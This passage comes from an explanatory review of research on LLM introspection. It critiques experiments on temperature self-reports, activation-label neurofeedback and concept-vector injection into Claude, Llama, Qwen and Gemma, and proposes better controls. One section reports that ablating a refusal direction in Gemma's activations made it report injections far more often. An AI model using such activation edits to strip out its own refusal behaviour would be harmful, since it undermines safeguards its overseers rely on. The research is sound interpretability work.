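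Morris and Plunkett originally exempted one kind of experiment from their criticism, in which a model reports that someone has injected a concept. They later added a note that bypassing might affect these experiments too.

### A stored fact or a process under way

The shared components might store a fact such as "Samsa likes loud machines", which the model looks up both when it chooses and when it reports. The report would then be more than a lucky guess or a stock phrase, because it would depend on something that drives the choice. But the model would be recalling a fact, as it recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia, rather than observing a decision as it makes it. Plunkett and colleagues call the stored version "cached self-knowledge". As Singh and colleagues point out, the method measures stable traits, so it provides little evidence about what happens in any one decision.

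Morris and Plunkett think the difference matters in practice because training can't give a model a stored fact about every situation it will meet. A model that has stored "I like loud washing machines" has nothing to look up when it faces a new kind of choice, but one that can observe its own decisions could still describe what influenced them.

The wording of the questions suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. Both teams showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, while telling it not to give its decision. An experimenter could ask the same question without the options. A stored fact would be just as easy to report, but a model that relies on observing its decisions would have none to observe. If its reports became less accurate without the options, and didn't improve when the experimenter restored the options but asked about a different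 buyer's preferences, that would be some evidence that the model had been using the decision itself.

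## Reporting internal quantities that the text already reveals

A preference acquired in training stays the same from one conversation to the next, so a model can recall it like any other fact. Some experimenters have instead asked models about quantities that change from run to run, such as the sampling temperature or a number calculated from the model's activations. These reports are easy to score because the experimenter can work out the right answer independently, but the model can often infer that answer from the text.

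### What temperature changes

Before picking each token, the software that runs a model raises every probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. The last column shows the average surprise of the chosen token, calculated from these original probabilities.

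| Temperature | Chance of each token | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 0.70 bits |
| 1 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 52%, 28%, 20% | 1.57 bits |

Temperature rescales the probabilities after the network has computed them, and the only record the model keeps of each pick is the token itself. The only trace of the temperature is therefore in the text, which anyone can read.

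The model may have an advantage over other readers because it can compare the tokens with its own probabilities. If its average surprise is higher than its entropy, which is 1.16 bits in the example, the temperature is probably above 1. Twenty tokens like these would usually be enough to tell a temperature of 0.5 from one of 2. Another model would have to use its own probabilities, which are a poorer guide. So if models relied on surprise, they should judge their own temperature better than another model's.

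### Ordinary and crazy sentences

Comșa and Shanahan counted Gemini's correct report that its sampling temperature was low as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had shaped the text Gemini used to work it out. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues suspected that models were only judging how creative the text was.

They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). Each model wrote at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, three times for each request, and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for sentences about fictional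 creatures.

The researchers then took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and compared three kinds of judgment. In self-reflection, the model that wrote the sentence judged it straight away. In within-model prediction, the same model judged it after being given the request and the sentence in a new conversation. In across-model prediction, a different model was given them. Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction.

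This is good evidence that the models couldn't reliably report their temperature, but weaker evidence about privileged access, because comparing scores can't show which model has better information when none can do the task. The mix of requests also pulled the scores toward 50%. A model that always answers "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one will be right about half the time on those requests, which make up two-thirds of the test. Even if it were 80% accurate on the plain requests, its overall accuracy would be only 60%.

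Self-reflection was also at a disadvantage because the models wrote their reflections at the temperature they were judging, which could be as high as 2, while the predictions all came from models at temperature 0. High temperatures may also have changed the sentences very little, because chat models often give one token nearly all the probability. If one token has a 99% probability and a single alternative has the other 1%, the model still picks the first about 96% of the time at a temperature of 1.5.

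Gemini's correct report is weak evidence for the same reason. A model that reports a low temperature after any ordinary sentence will be right whenever the temperature is low. The temperature may have influenced Gemini's text, but the later results suggest that the report depends much more on the wording of the request.

### Labels made from activations

Activations are a better target than temperature because they are inside the model. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can report its activations. It adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

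1. Collect short first-person accounts of actions, some of them wrong. One account in the collection is "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another has "hated" in place of "loved".
2. Choose a direction in the activations, which is a list of weights with one weight for each number in an activation.
3. Run each account through the model, average its activations at one layer across all the tokens, multiply by the weights and add up the results.
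4. Label the account 1 if the total is above the median and 0 if it is below.
5. Show the model many labeled accounts and tell it that the label is a score for the activation of its "brain". Then show it a new account and see which label it finds more likely.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, and the median total was 0.5. An account with average activations of 2 and 1 would have a total of 2.0 and get the label 1. One with averages of 1 and −1 would have a total of −0.2 and get the label 0. The model isn't given the totals or the weights, so it has to infer what the labels mean from the examples.

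One of the directions, the moral direction, best separated wrong actions from acceptable ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it was given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early components than on the later ones. A classifier that used the activations directly did much better than the model. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

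But a model could learn the moral labels without monitoring its activations. If most of the accounts labeled 1 describe something wrong, it only has to determine whether the new account does too. Li and colleagues point out that the labels come from the model's activations and not from the original moral ratings, which the model never receives. But the model can infer whether the action is wrong from the account, without the ratings.

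### Predicting the labels from the words alone

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral ratings before they calculated the direction. The resulting direction no longer separates wrong actions from acceptable ones, but it still defines a label for every account, and anyone who could read the activations could in principle predict that label perfectly. The model's accuracy at predicting these labels fell to near what it would get by always giving the more common one.

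The shuffled task might be too hard even for a model with full access to its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and saw at most 499 examples, so many different directions would have fitted them. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that could take in more examples than its activations have numbers, and got the same result. This addresses the shortage of examples, but an arbitrary direction may still be too hard to learn. Someone who can tell when they are hungry would probably fail to learn to report a random weighted sum of thousands of nerve signals.

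For the principal components, Singh and colleagues built a baseline that used only the words of each account. Every token has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents it before the network does any processing. They averaged the embeddings in each account, which discards word order, and trained a probe to predict the labels from the average. With the same number of examples, the probe matched or beat the model on the first component, and results for other components were similar. The first component may therefore reflect something as simple as an account's subject or length.

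Li and colleagues also asked models to change their activations toward one of the labels. The models could do this fairly well when they wrote their own sentence, but Singh and colleagues reply that the models could simply be controlling what they write. For example, a model that has worked out that the label 1 means wrongdoing could move its activations toward that label by writing about wrongdoing.

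That reply doesn't cover a version in which the experimenters supplied the sentence and the model could change only how it processed that sentence. The effect was much smaller in this version but didn't disappear. The remaining effect may be due only to context. An instruction to imitate the accounts of bad behavior could lead a model to interpret the next sentence in the context of bad behavior, much as a person warned about a liar hears the liar's next remark differently.

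### Remembered and supplied facts

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose a quantity that is harder to guess from the text. They gave a model a false statement that conflicted with something it had learned, then asked it a question about that fact. For example, they told it that the capital of France is New York and asked it for the capital. The false statement appeared either alone or with a claimed source, such as *Encyclopedia Britannica* or an anonymous Reddit post. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

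To measure how strongly "Paris" figured in that reasoning, the researchers took the activations for each token at many layers. They put each activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and had the model continue the text several times. An activation scored 1 if "Paris" appeared in any continuation and 0 otherwise. The dominance of "Paris" is the average of these scores. If 900 of 2,000 activations produced "Paris", its dominance would be 0.45. The researchers calculated the dominance of "New York" in the same way.

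They then sorted each set of scores into low, middle and high, and labeled them 1, 2 and 3. The model saw 30 questions with their labels, ten for each label, and had to label new questions without reasoning about them or answering them. The label therefore described activations from an earlier run, and the model had to predict how it would process the question, as in the experiments on hypothetical prompts.

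Singh and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same data, using only embeddings. One kind received the subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York"), and the other received the two competing answers ("Paris" and "New York"). Neither received the question, the source or any sign that the statement was false. The table gives the percentage of labels each kind predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 33% right.

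| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe of subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe of both answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes may be detecting how often a name appears in text. Models tend to remember facts about well-known things better and to be harder to talk out of them, so name frequency is a form of question-side information. It would also explain why accuracy barely fell, from 47% to 45%, when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used different kinds of false statements in the examples than in the test.

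Random guessing is a low standard here because the three labels weren't equally common in the test. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report how a predictor that always gives the most common label would do on another measure. Those figures imply that this predictor would have been right about 56% of the time in at least one of the four columns, more than either model achieved in any of them. On a test with equal numbers of each label, where random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, the models scored 39 to 47% and the probes 48 to 54%, so the models' ability is real but small.

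### What the controls can show

The probes had an advantage in this comparison. They trained on 450 questions, while the models saw 30 examples, and the experimenters had already picked out the relevant names for the probes. With only 30 examples, the probes might have scored lower than the models. But the number of examples the probes needed doesn't affect Singh and colleagues' claim that the words contain enough information to reach the models' scores. It would matter if they were claiming that probes are better predictors than models.

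Whether the models used that information is a separate question. You could predict fairly well how thirsty people are from the temperature and how long ago they last had a drink, but it wouldn't follow that people work out their own thirst that way. Similarly, Singh and colleagues accept that a model might read a label from its activations even if the label can be predicted from the words.

Some of the evidence from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues is harder to explain from the words alone. They had Llama and Gemma predict each other's labels as well as their own in 356 cases where the two models' internal scores disagreed. Each model did better on its own labels. Singh and colleagues don't discuss this test, and the embedding probes can't account for the result, since both models could read the same questions.

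The researchers' choice of cases allows another explanation, however. In all 356, one answer was clearly dominant in Gemma while the two were nearly balanced in Llama, so the correct labels for the two models would have followed different patterns. If Gemma tended to give extreme labels and Llama didn't, each would do better on its own labels without knowing anything about itself. Adding cases where one answer was dominant in Llama and the two were balanced in Gemma would test this, because a fixed tendency toward certain labels would then hurt each model as often as it helped.

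### Changing the state but not the text

A more direct test is to change the activations without changing the words. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added an activation encoding the false answer while the model processed the question. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and as low in 20%, down from 54%. Across both models and both answers, the labels moved by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction. Adding an activation for an unrelated name moved them by only 0.09, so the models weren't just reacting to a disturbance.

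No one who read only the question could have predicted that change. Singh and colleagues reply that the result doesn't require introspection either. If a model estimates dominance from the names in the question, adding more "New York" to its activations is like making the name more prominent in the question. The estimate would rise even if the model never examined its own reasoning. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede much the same. They also note that they chose the added activation with the same method that defines the labels, which makes some agreement between the two likely.

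The researchers also looked for signs that models use information about their internal conflicts. In some prompts they told Llama to trust the user if there was a conflict, and in others to trust its own knowledge. In cases where Llama had given the true answer, they then strengthened both answers in its activations. This changed the final answer in 10.3% of cases when Llama was told to trust the user and in 1.4% when it was told to trust its own knowledge. They take this as a sign that Llama detects the conflict and then follows the instruction.

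A simpler explanation is that an instruction to trust the user had already brought Llama closer to giving the false answer, so a push of the same size was more likely to make it give that answer. The researchers could check this by comparing cases in which the two answers were equally close before the push. If the instruction still made a large difference, their interpretation would be more convincing.

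Asking a model where a change occurred avoids some of these problems. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers added a concept vector to the activations at one of ten labeled words, or at none of them, and asked the model which word it was. The prompt was the same every time, so guessing from the text would identify the right word 10% of the time. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights were right 44 to 66% of the time on average. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, but the text of the prompt still can't explain them.

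Training might make such reports more reliable, since a model trained on changes to its activations can't learn the right answers from the text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered one part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked the model what had changed. None of eight open models reported the changes well enough to count as detecting them. A model fine-tuned for this task correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training.

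Even a perfect score doesn't show how the trained model achieves it. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. For example, their threshold rule for the size of an activation vector could work just as well on directions the model had never encountered.

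## Noticing an injected concept, or leaning toward yes

Some models can report changes to their activations without being trained to. In the best-known experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their neural networks and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said yes and named the right concept. Nothing in the conversation revealed the answer, so a simpler explanation has to come from how the injection affects the model's output.

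### The experiment on Claude

The procedure had five steps.

1. Make a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, such as "volcanoes", by the same method as the vector for "bread" in the prefill experiment.
2. Tell the model that it will receive an injected thought about some word in half of the trials. The model's reply is "Ok."
3. Begin adding the vector to the activations at one layer, starting just before the words "Trial 1", and keep adding it while the model replies.
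4. Ask "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about.
5. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the reply.

A trial was a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Base models often did, and their success rate with an injection was no higher than their rate of false claims without one.

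Opus 4.1 failed most trials. It usually did not detect a weak injection. Sometimes it denied an injection while showing its effects, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With a strong injection, it could talk about the concept instead of answering the question. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

A model that writes the injected concept before reporting an injection could have inferred the injection from its own reply. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence for no reason, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. A model that reports an injected thought in its opening words has no earlier text of its own to infer this from. But the timing doesn't show that the report describes the injection, because anything that makes a model more likely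 to begin with "yes" could also produce an early report.

Lindsey ran these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer Claude models. Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, so they have tested simpler explanations on open models.

### How one push can change one answer and not another

The injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". It did not say "yes" more often. This seems to rule out a general bias toward "yes", but that conclusion depends on how sure the model was of each answer before the injection.

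The log-odds of "yes" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". It is zero when the two are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. Suppose a model is fairly sure that it has no injected thought and extremely sure that people can't breathe underwater, and an injection then adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question.

| Question | Log-odds before | Chance of "yes" before | Log-odds after | Chance of "yes" after |
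|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | +1 | 73% |
| Can people breathe underwater? | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |

The push is the same for both kinds of question, but an experimenter who only counted answers would conclude that the injection affected just the question about thoughts. Claude's results could have arisen this way. Claude gave no false positives in 100 trials, which is compatible with a 3% chance of "yes", or log-odds of about −3.5. A push of 2.1 would raise that chance to 20%, while a question that began at log-odds of −10 would still get "yes" less than once in 2,000 trials. Lindsey's control would be more convincing if the unrelated questions had been about as uncertain as the one about thoughts.

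Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, therefore compared the log-odds themselves in Llama 3.1 8B. A strong injection at the earliest layer they tested raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 on the question about an injected thought and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same model.

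Without the factual questions, the experiment would have looked like a success. After correcting for Llama's general preference for "no", Hahami and colleagues calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3% for that injection. But Llama's log-odds of "yes" started at −3.96, so an average increase of 3.19 would still leave the chance of "yes" at only about 32%. The high score shows that the injection reliably moved the answer toward "yes", but it moved the answers to the factual questions just as far.

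### A pull toward uncertainty

A 2026 forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families. On average, injections raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.01 more on the question about thoughts than on factual questions, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the difference varied widely between models. The shift was 4.14 greater on the question about thoughts in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 2.83 smaller in one with 32 billion.

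The author explains most of the variation by how confident a model was before the injection. Injections tended to pull log-odds toward zero, so a firm "no" moved toward "yes" and vice versa. For example, several models became less sure of facts such as the Earth being round. An earlier post, *Introspection or confusion?*, had also attributed the effect in small models to noise.

If injections work this way, the difference between the two shifts is a poor measure of self-knowledge. Suppose an injection halves every log-odds. A question that began at −8 would move by 4, and one that began at −3 would move by only 1.5. A model would then appear to introspect if it started out more certain that it had no injected thoughts than it was about the facts. If it started out more certain about the facts, its answers to the factual questions would shift more.

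The same post describes a test that avoids this problem. The question named a concept, such as oceans, and the experimenter injected either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that their answers didn't depend on which concept was injected, but a model could still have detected that something was wrong without identifying the concept.

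### Asking which sentence changed

A general push toward "yes" can't help a model say where an injection occurred. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which it was. They did this for each sentence in turn, so the text gave no clue. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

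Both abilities depended on injecting the concept early. Accuracy in finding the sentence fell to chance when the concept was injected after layer 8 of Llama's 32, whereas Claude did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Llama may therefore have succeeded through a different process.

Other researchers have used location to avoid response bias. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* reported that accuracy in choosing among five sentences rose with model size. The earlier experiment with ten labeled words, in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, included another control that put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its vector. Accuracy was low, so the models weren't just looking for a word related to the concept.

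The injection can't have produced these results just by making the model more likely to say "yes", but it could have biased the answers in another way. It might make a sentence more prominent in the model's processing, and the model might tend to give the number of the most prominent sentence whatever the question. An experimenter could test this by asking which sentence is the shortest. If the injection also shifted that answer toward the altered sentence, the model could find the sentence without recognizing that anything had been altered.

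### Different prompts and opposite directions

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. With Lindsey's wording and several others, both models detected a moderate share of injections and had no false positives. One of these versions allowed a model that detected nothing to talk about any concept. With this wording, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of Lindsey's 50 trials, almost as often as with the original. The models therefore probably don't claim to detect a thought just so they can mention the concept.

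The absence of false positives is weaker evidence against response bias than it may seem. Experimenters count false positives in trials without an injection, where nothing pushes the model toward "yes". If an injection made the model say "yes" to any question, its false positive rate could still be zero.

The prompt also had to explain the situation well. Both models detected fewer injections and had more false positives when the prompt didn't mention injections, or when it described them as something "on the tip of your tongue". Similarly, when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to refer to the injected concept.

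A better test of the bias explanation used opposite directions. Subtracting the vector for "justice" from the one for "bread" gives the exact opposite of subtracting "bread" from "justice". If a vector works by pointing partly in a direction that makes the model say "yes", and one of these directions makes "yes" more likely, the other should make it less likely. Yet among 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected well, both directions triggered detection in 23.3%, compared with 3.2% for poorly detected concepts. Reversed concept vectors also worked on Opus 4.1, at twice the strength Lindsey had used in the main experiment.

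So a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation. A pull toward uncertainty could work in both directions, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between 23.3% and 3.2% unless the vectors for well-detected concepts were also larger. It also can't raise the chance of "yes" above 50%, but Gemma claimed detection in 66% of trials with the well-detected concepts. Gemma seems to be more sensitive to some kinds of disturbance than to others. Random vectors also had less effect than concept vectors on Opus 4.1. They had to be much larger to have an effect, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100.

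Macar and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse requests makes it report injections less often. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that Gemma can detect more than it normally reports.

However, Gemma's ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one may not have changed. In signal detection terms, assuming bell curves with equal spread, the rates after removing the refusal direction imply that its internal evidence differed by about 1.8 standard deviations between the two kinds of trial. The original detection rate implies almost the same separation if the original false positive rate was 0.1%, but only 1.1 standard deviations if it was 1%. The measured rate was zero, and distinguishing between these possibilities would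 take a very large number of trials. Removing the refusal direction may only have made Gemma more willing to say "yes", which would still support the conclusion that it normally holds back.

### Removing the injection before asking

In most of these experiments, the vector was still present when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for one of nine concepts only while Qwen2.5 Coder 32B processed a user's message and a fixed reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The only trace of the injection was in the activations the model had stored for the earlier text.

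When given only a bare explanation of the experiment, the model almost always said "no". The experimenters then added a document that explained how a model can use its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Meaningless text or text about gardening, of the same length, had much less effect.

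Converting these averages to log-odds shows that the document did more than make the model less sure of its "no".

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare explanation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.4 |

If the injection had raised the log-odds by 0.4 in both cases, the probability with the document would have reached only about 1.2%. The injection itself had a much larger effect when the model had read about introspection.

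The control questions also make a general effect unlikely. If injection added 4.4 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, a 50% chance of "yes" would rise to about 99%. But on questions without a right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the probability moved by at most 8 percentage points. If injection instead pulled the log-odds toward zero, it would have to shrink them by 91% to explain the result. A factual question that began at −10 would then end near −0.9, or about a 30% chance of "yes", but the probabilities on factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. These calculations are rough because the reported probabilities are averages over concepts that may have behaved very differently, but the gaps are large.

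Other controls are less favorable. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the prompts it moved more than it did on the question about injections. An injection can therefore greatly change some unrelated answers, even after the experimenters have removed it.

The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did about as well when it was falsely told that someone had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish what kind of change had occurred. It did better with a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent, reaching 84% with one prompt. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out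 that a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was still active, without detecting that it had been injected.

### Whether naming the concept is further evidence

Injecting a volcano vector makes a model talk about volcanoes whether or not it has noticed anything. A push toward "yes" followed by a push toward "volcanoes" would therefore make Claude say that it detects an injected thought about volcanoes, even if it had noticed nothing. The correct name makes the report seem much more impressive, but Lindsey agrees that it isn't surprising once the model has said "yes". He thinks the initial detection is what needs explaining.

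Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models that detect an injection can identify the injected concept. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the layers where detection was highest, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, not counting incoherent replies. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Neither had any false positives, but only 30 of Qwen's trials and 50 of Llama's had no injection.

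*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a smaller experiment in which none of 400 trials succeeded by Lindsey's standard. The author injected only two concepts, used layers 70 to 100, and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama detected injections much more often at layer 30 than at layer 70, where it claimed to detect only 4.3% of them. The choice of layers may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

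When Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. This was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen chooses "apple" with a probability of 97%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, much like what people might say if they had to guess, rather than things related to the injected concept, as one would expect if the models had partial access to it.

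Three further experiments separated detection from naming.

- **A hint in the text.** The experimenters replaced the model's "Ok" with the name of the concept. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. It produced no false positives without an injection.
- **An earlier stop.** When they injected the concept only until the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before. But it mentioned the concept much less, especially after injections at later layers.
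- **The timing of guesses.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply. Correct ones came later, at about 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to overcome the habit of saying "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, then produce a name by other means. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer the causes of their own behavior from general theories. If Claude works the same way, the correct names in Lindsey's experiment add little evidence for introspection. Lindsey's 20% would also understate how often Claude detected something, because it counts only the trials in which Claude gave the correct name.

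Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen identified injected concepts better when it could choose from a list. After removing the vector, they gave it a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. With the best prompt, probabilities read from one of the last layers favored the right answer 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The answer was a number, so a tendency to say the concept's name can't explain the successes.

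But this still doesn't require the model to recognize an injection. If some trace of "death" remains in the stored activations, the word "death" in the list may match it and stand out. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it, but they also found that prompts which improved detection improved identification in the 32-billion-weight Qwen (a correlation of 0.68). They found no clear relationship in two larger models.

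### False claims about hands and cows

If naming the concept adds so little, the case for introspection depends on the model's "yes". Lederman and Mahowald tested that answer with questions closer in form to Lindsey's than plain factual questions are. They asked Qwen whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Each prompt said this would happen in half of the trials. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and said "yes" about the cow 16% of the time. Its detection rates for injected thoughts were higher, at 30 to 60% in the same range of layers.

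Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of introspection beyond a bias toward "yes". But the problem with counting answers applies here too. If an injection raised "yes" to 60% on the question about thoughts and 29% on the question about hands, the log-odds of "yes" would differ by 1.3. The same gap might have existed before the injection, because Qwen was surer that it had no hands. Thirty trials without a false positive can't rule this out.

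The probabilities of "yes" and "no" also provide some evidence that the models notice injections. A technique called the logit lens estimates what a model would say if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. Even in trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at these layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection. On plain factual questions, injections tended to lower that ratio. This counts against the explanation that injections push models toward "yes" on every question, but the comparison doesn't include the questions about hands and cows, where the bias was strongest.

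In another control, the experimenters gave Qwen the transcript of a conversation with a different model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence either way, but when they injected a concept into Qwen itself, it often said "yes". At many layers it did so as often as when asked about itself, so its self-reports at those layers can't count as introspection.

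At some early layers, Qwen said "yes" much less often about the other model than about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew the claim after equally long prompts about Qwen itself lowered the detection rate in the same way, which suggested that prompt length explained most of the difference. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen said "yes" more often than with the long one, but often still less than when asked about itself.

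A fairer control, which only Anthropic can run on Claude, would match the questions by confidence. Before injecting anything, an experimenter could measure the log-odds of "yes" for many false claims in the same format, and keep those that the model denies as firmly as it denies having an injected thought. If injections then raised the log-odds of "yes" far more for the question about an injected thought than for the matched claims, neither a general push toward "yes" nor a pull toward uncertainty could explain the difference.

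## What a model detects when it reports an injection

A general push toward "yes" can't easily explain all the reports of injections, so it is reasonable to accept that some models notice something, though it is less clear what. In Lindsey's experiment, each trial either had an injection or was normal, so "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A model that could tell only that something was unusual would have scored as well as one that could detect changes to its activations.

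### A trial that is unusual only in its text

Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. In these trials, they began the prompt with statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi", and injected nothing. Like an injected vector, these statements push the model toward a concept, but they do so through readable text.

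In one version of the test, the model could only answer whether it had an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B behaved much as Claude had, with few false claims in normal trials and a fair number of correct ones after injections. But they also labeled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the injection trials and 48.5% of the gaslight trials.

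This result is ambiguous, because neither answer fits a gaslight trial well. A person who has been told a dozen times that they are obsessed with sushi could reasonably say "yes" when asked whether anyone has put a thought in their mind. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version that added a third possible answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and leaned toward "injected thought", Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to tell injections from manipulated prompts.

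The table shows Llama's answers, in percent, when the experimenters set out the same task as a conversation.

| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a thought | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama said that something had happened in 78% of the injection trials and 45% of the gaslight trials. When it said so, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt, so it may have been slightly able to tell them apart. But the results varied widely between concepts, and the experimenters reported the layer and strength at which Llama was most accurate.

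Failing this test is weaker evidence against self-monitoring than it may seem. Llama answered "nothing" in 55% of the gaslight trials, although the prompt repeatedly told it to talk about one subject. That looks like a failure to read the prompt or understand the question rather than to introspect. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a model with only a vague sense that something was off could check the prompt for talk of obsessions, find none, and conclude that someone had injected a thought. Singh and colleagues agree that passing would not establish second-order representation, and they point out that a genuine monitor might register what is in its states without knowing how that content got there.

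The choice of layer also matters. In the main experiment, Llama's best results came from injections at layer 2 of 80. Activations there are still close to the words of the prompt, so these injections may have been more like changes to the text than Lindsey's, which were made about two-thirds of the way through Claude. The two-answer test on Gemma used layer 8. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an average detection rate of 38% for the same model with injections at layer 37, so a three-way test at that layer would be more informative.

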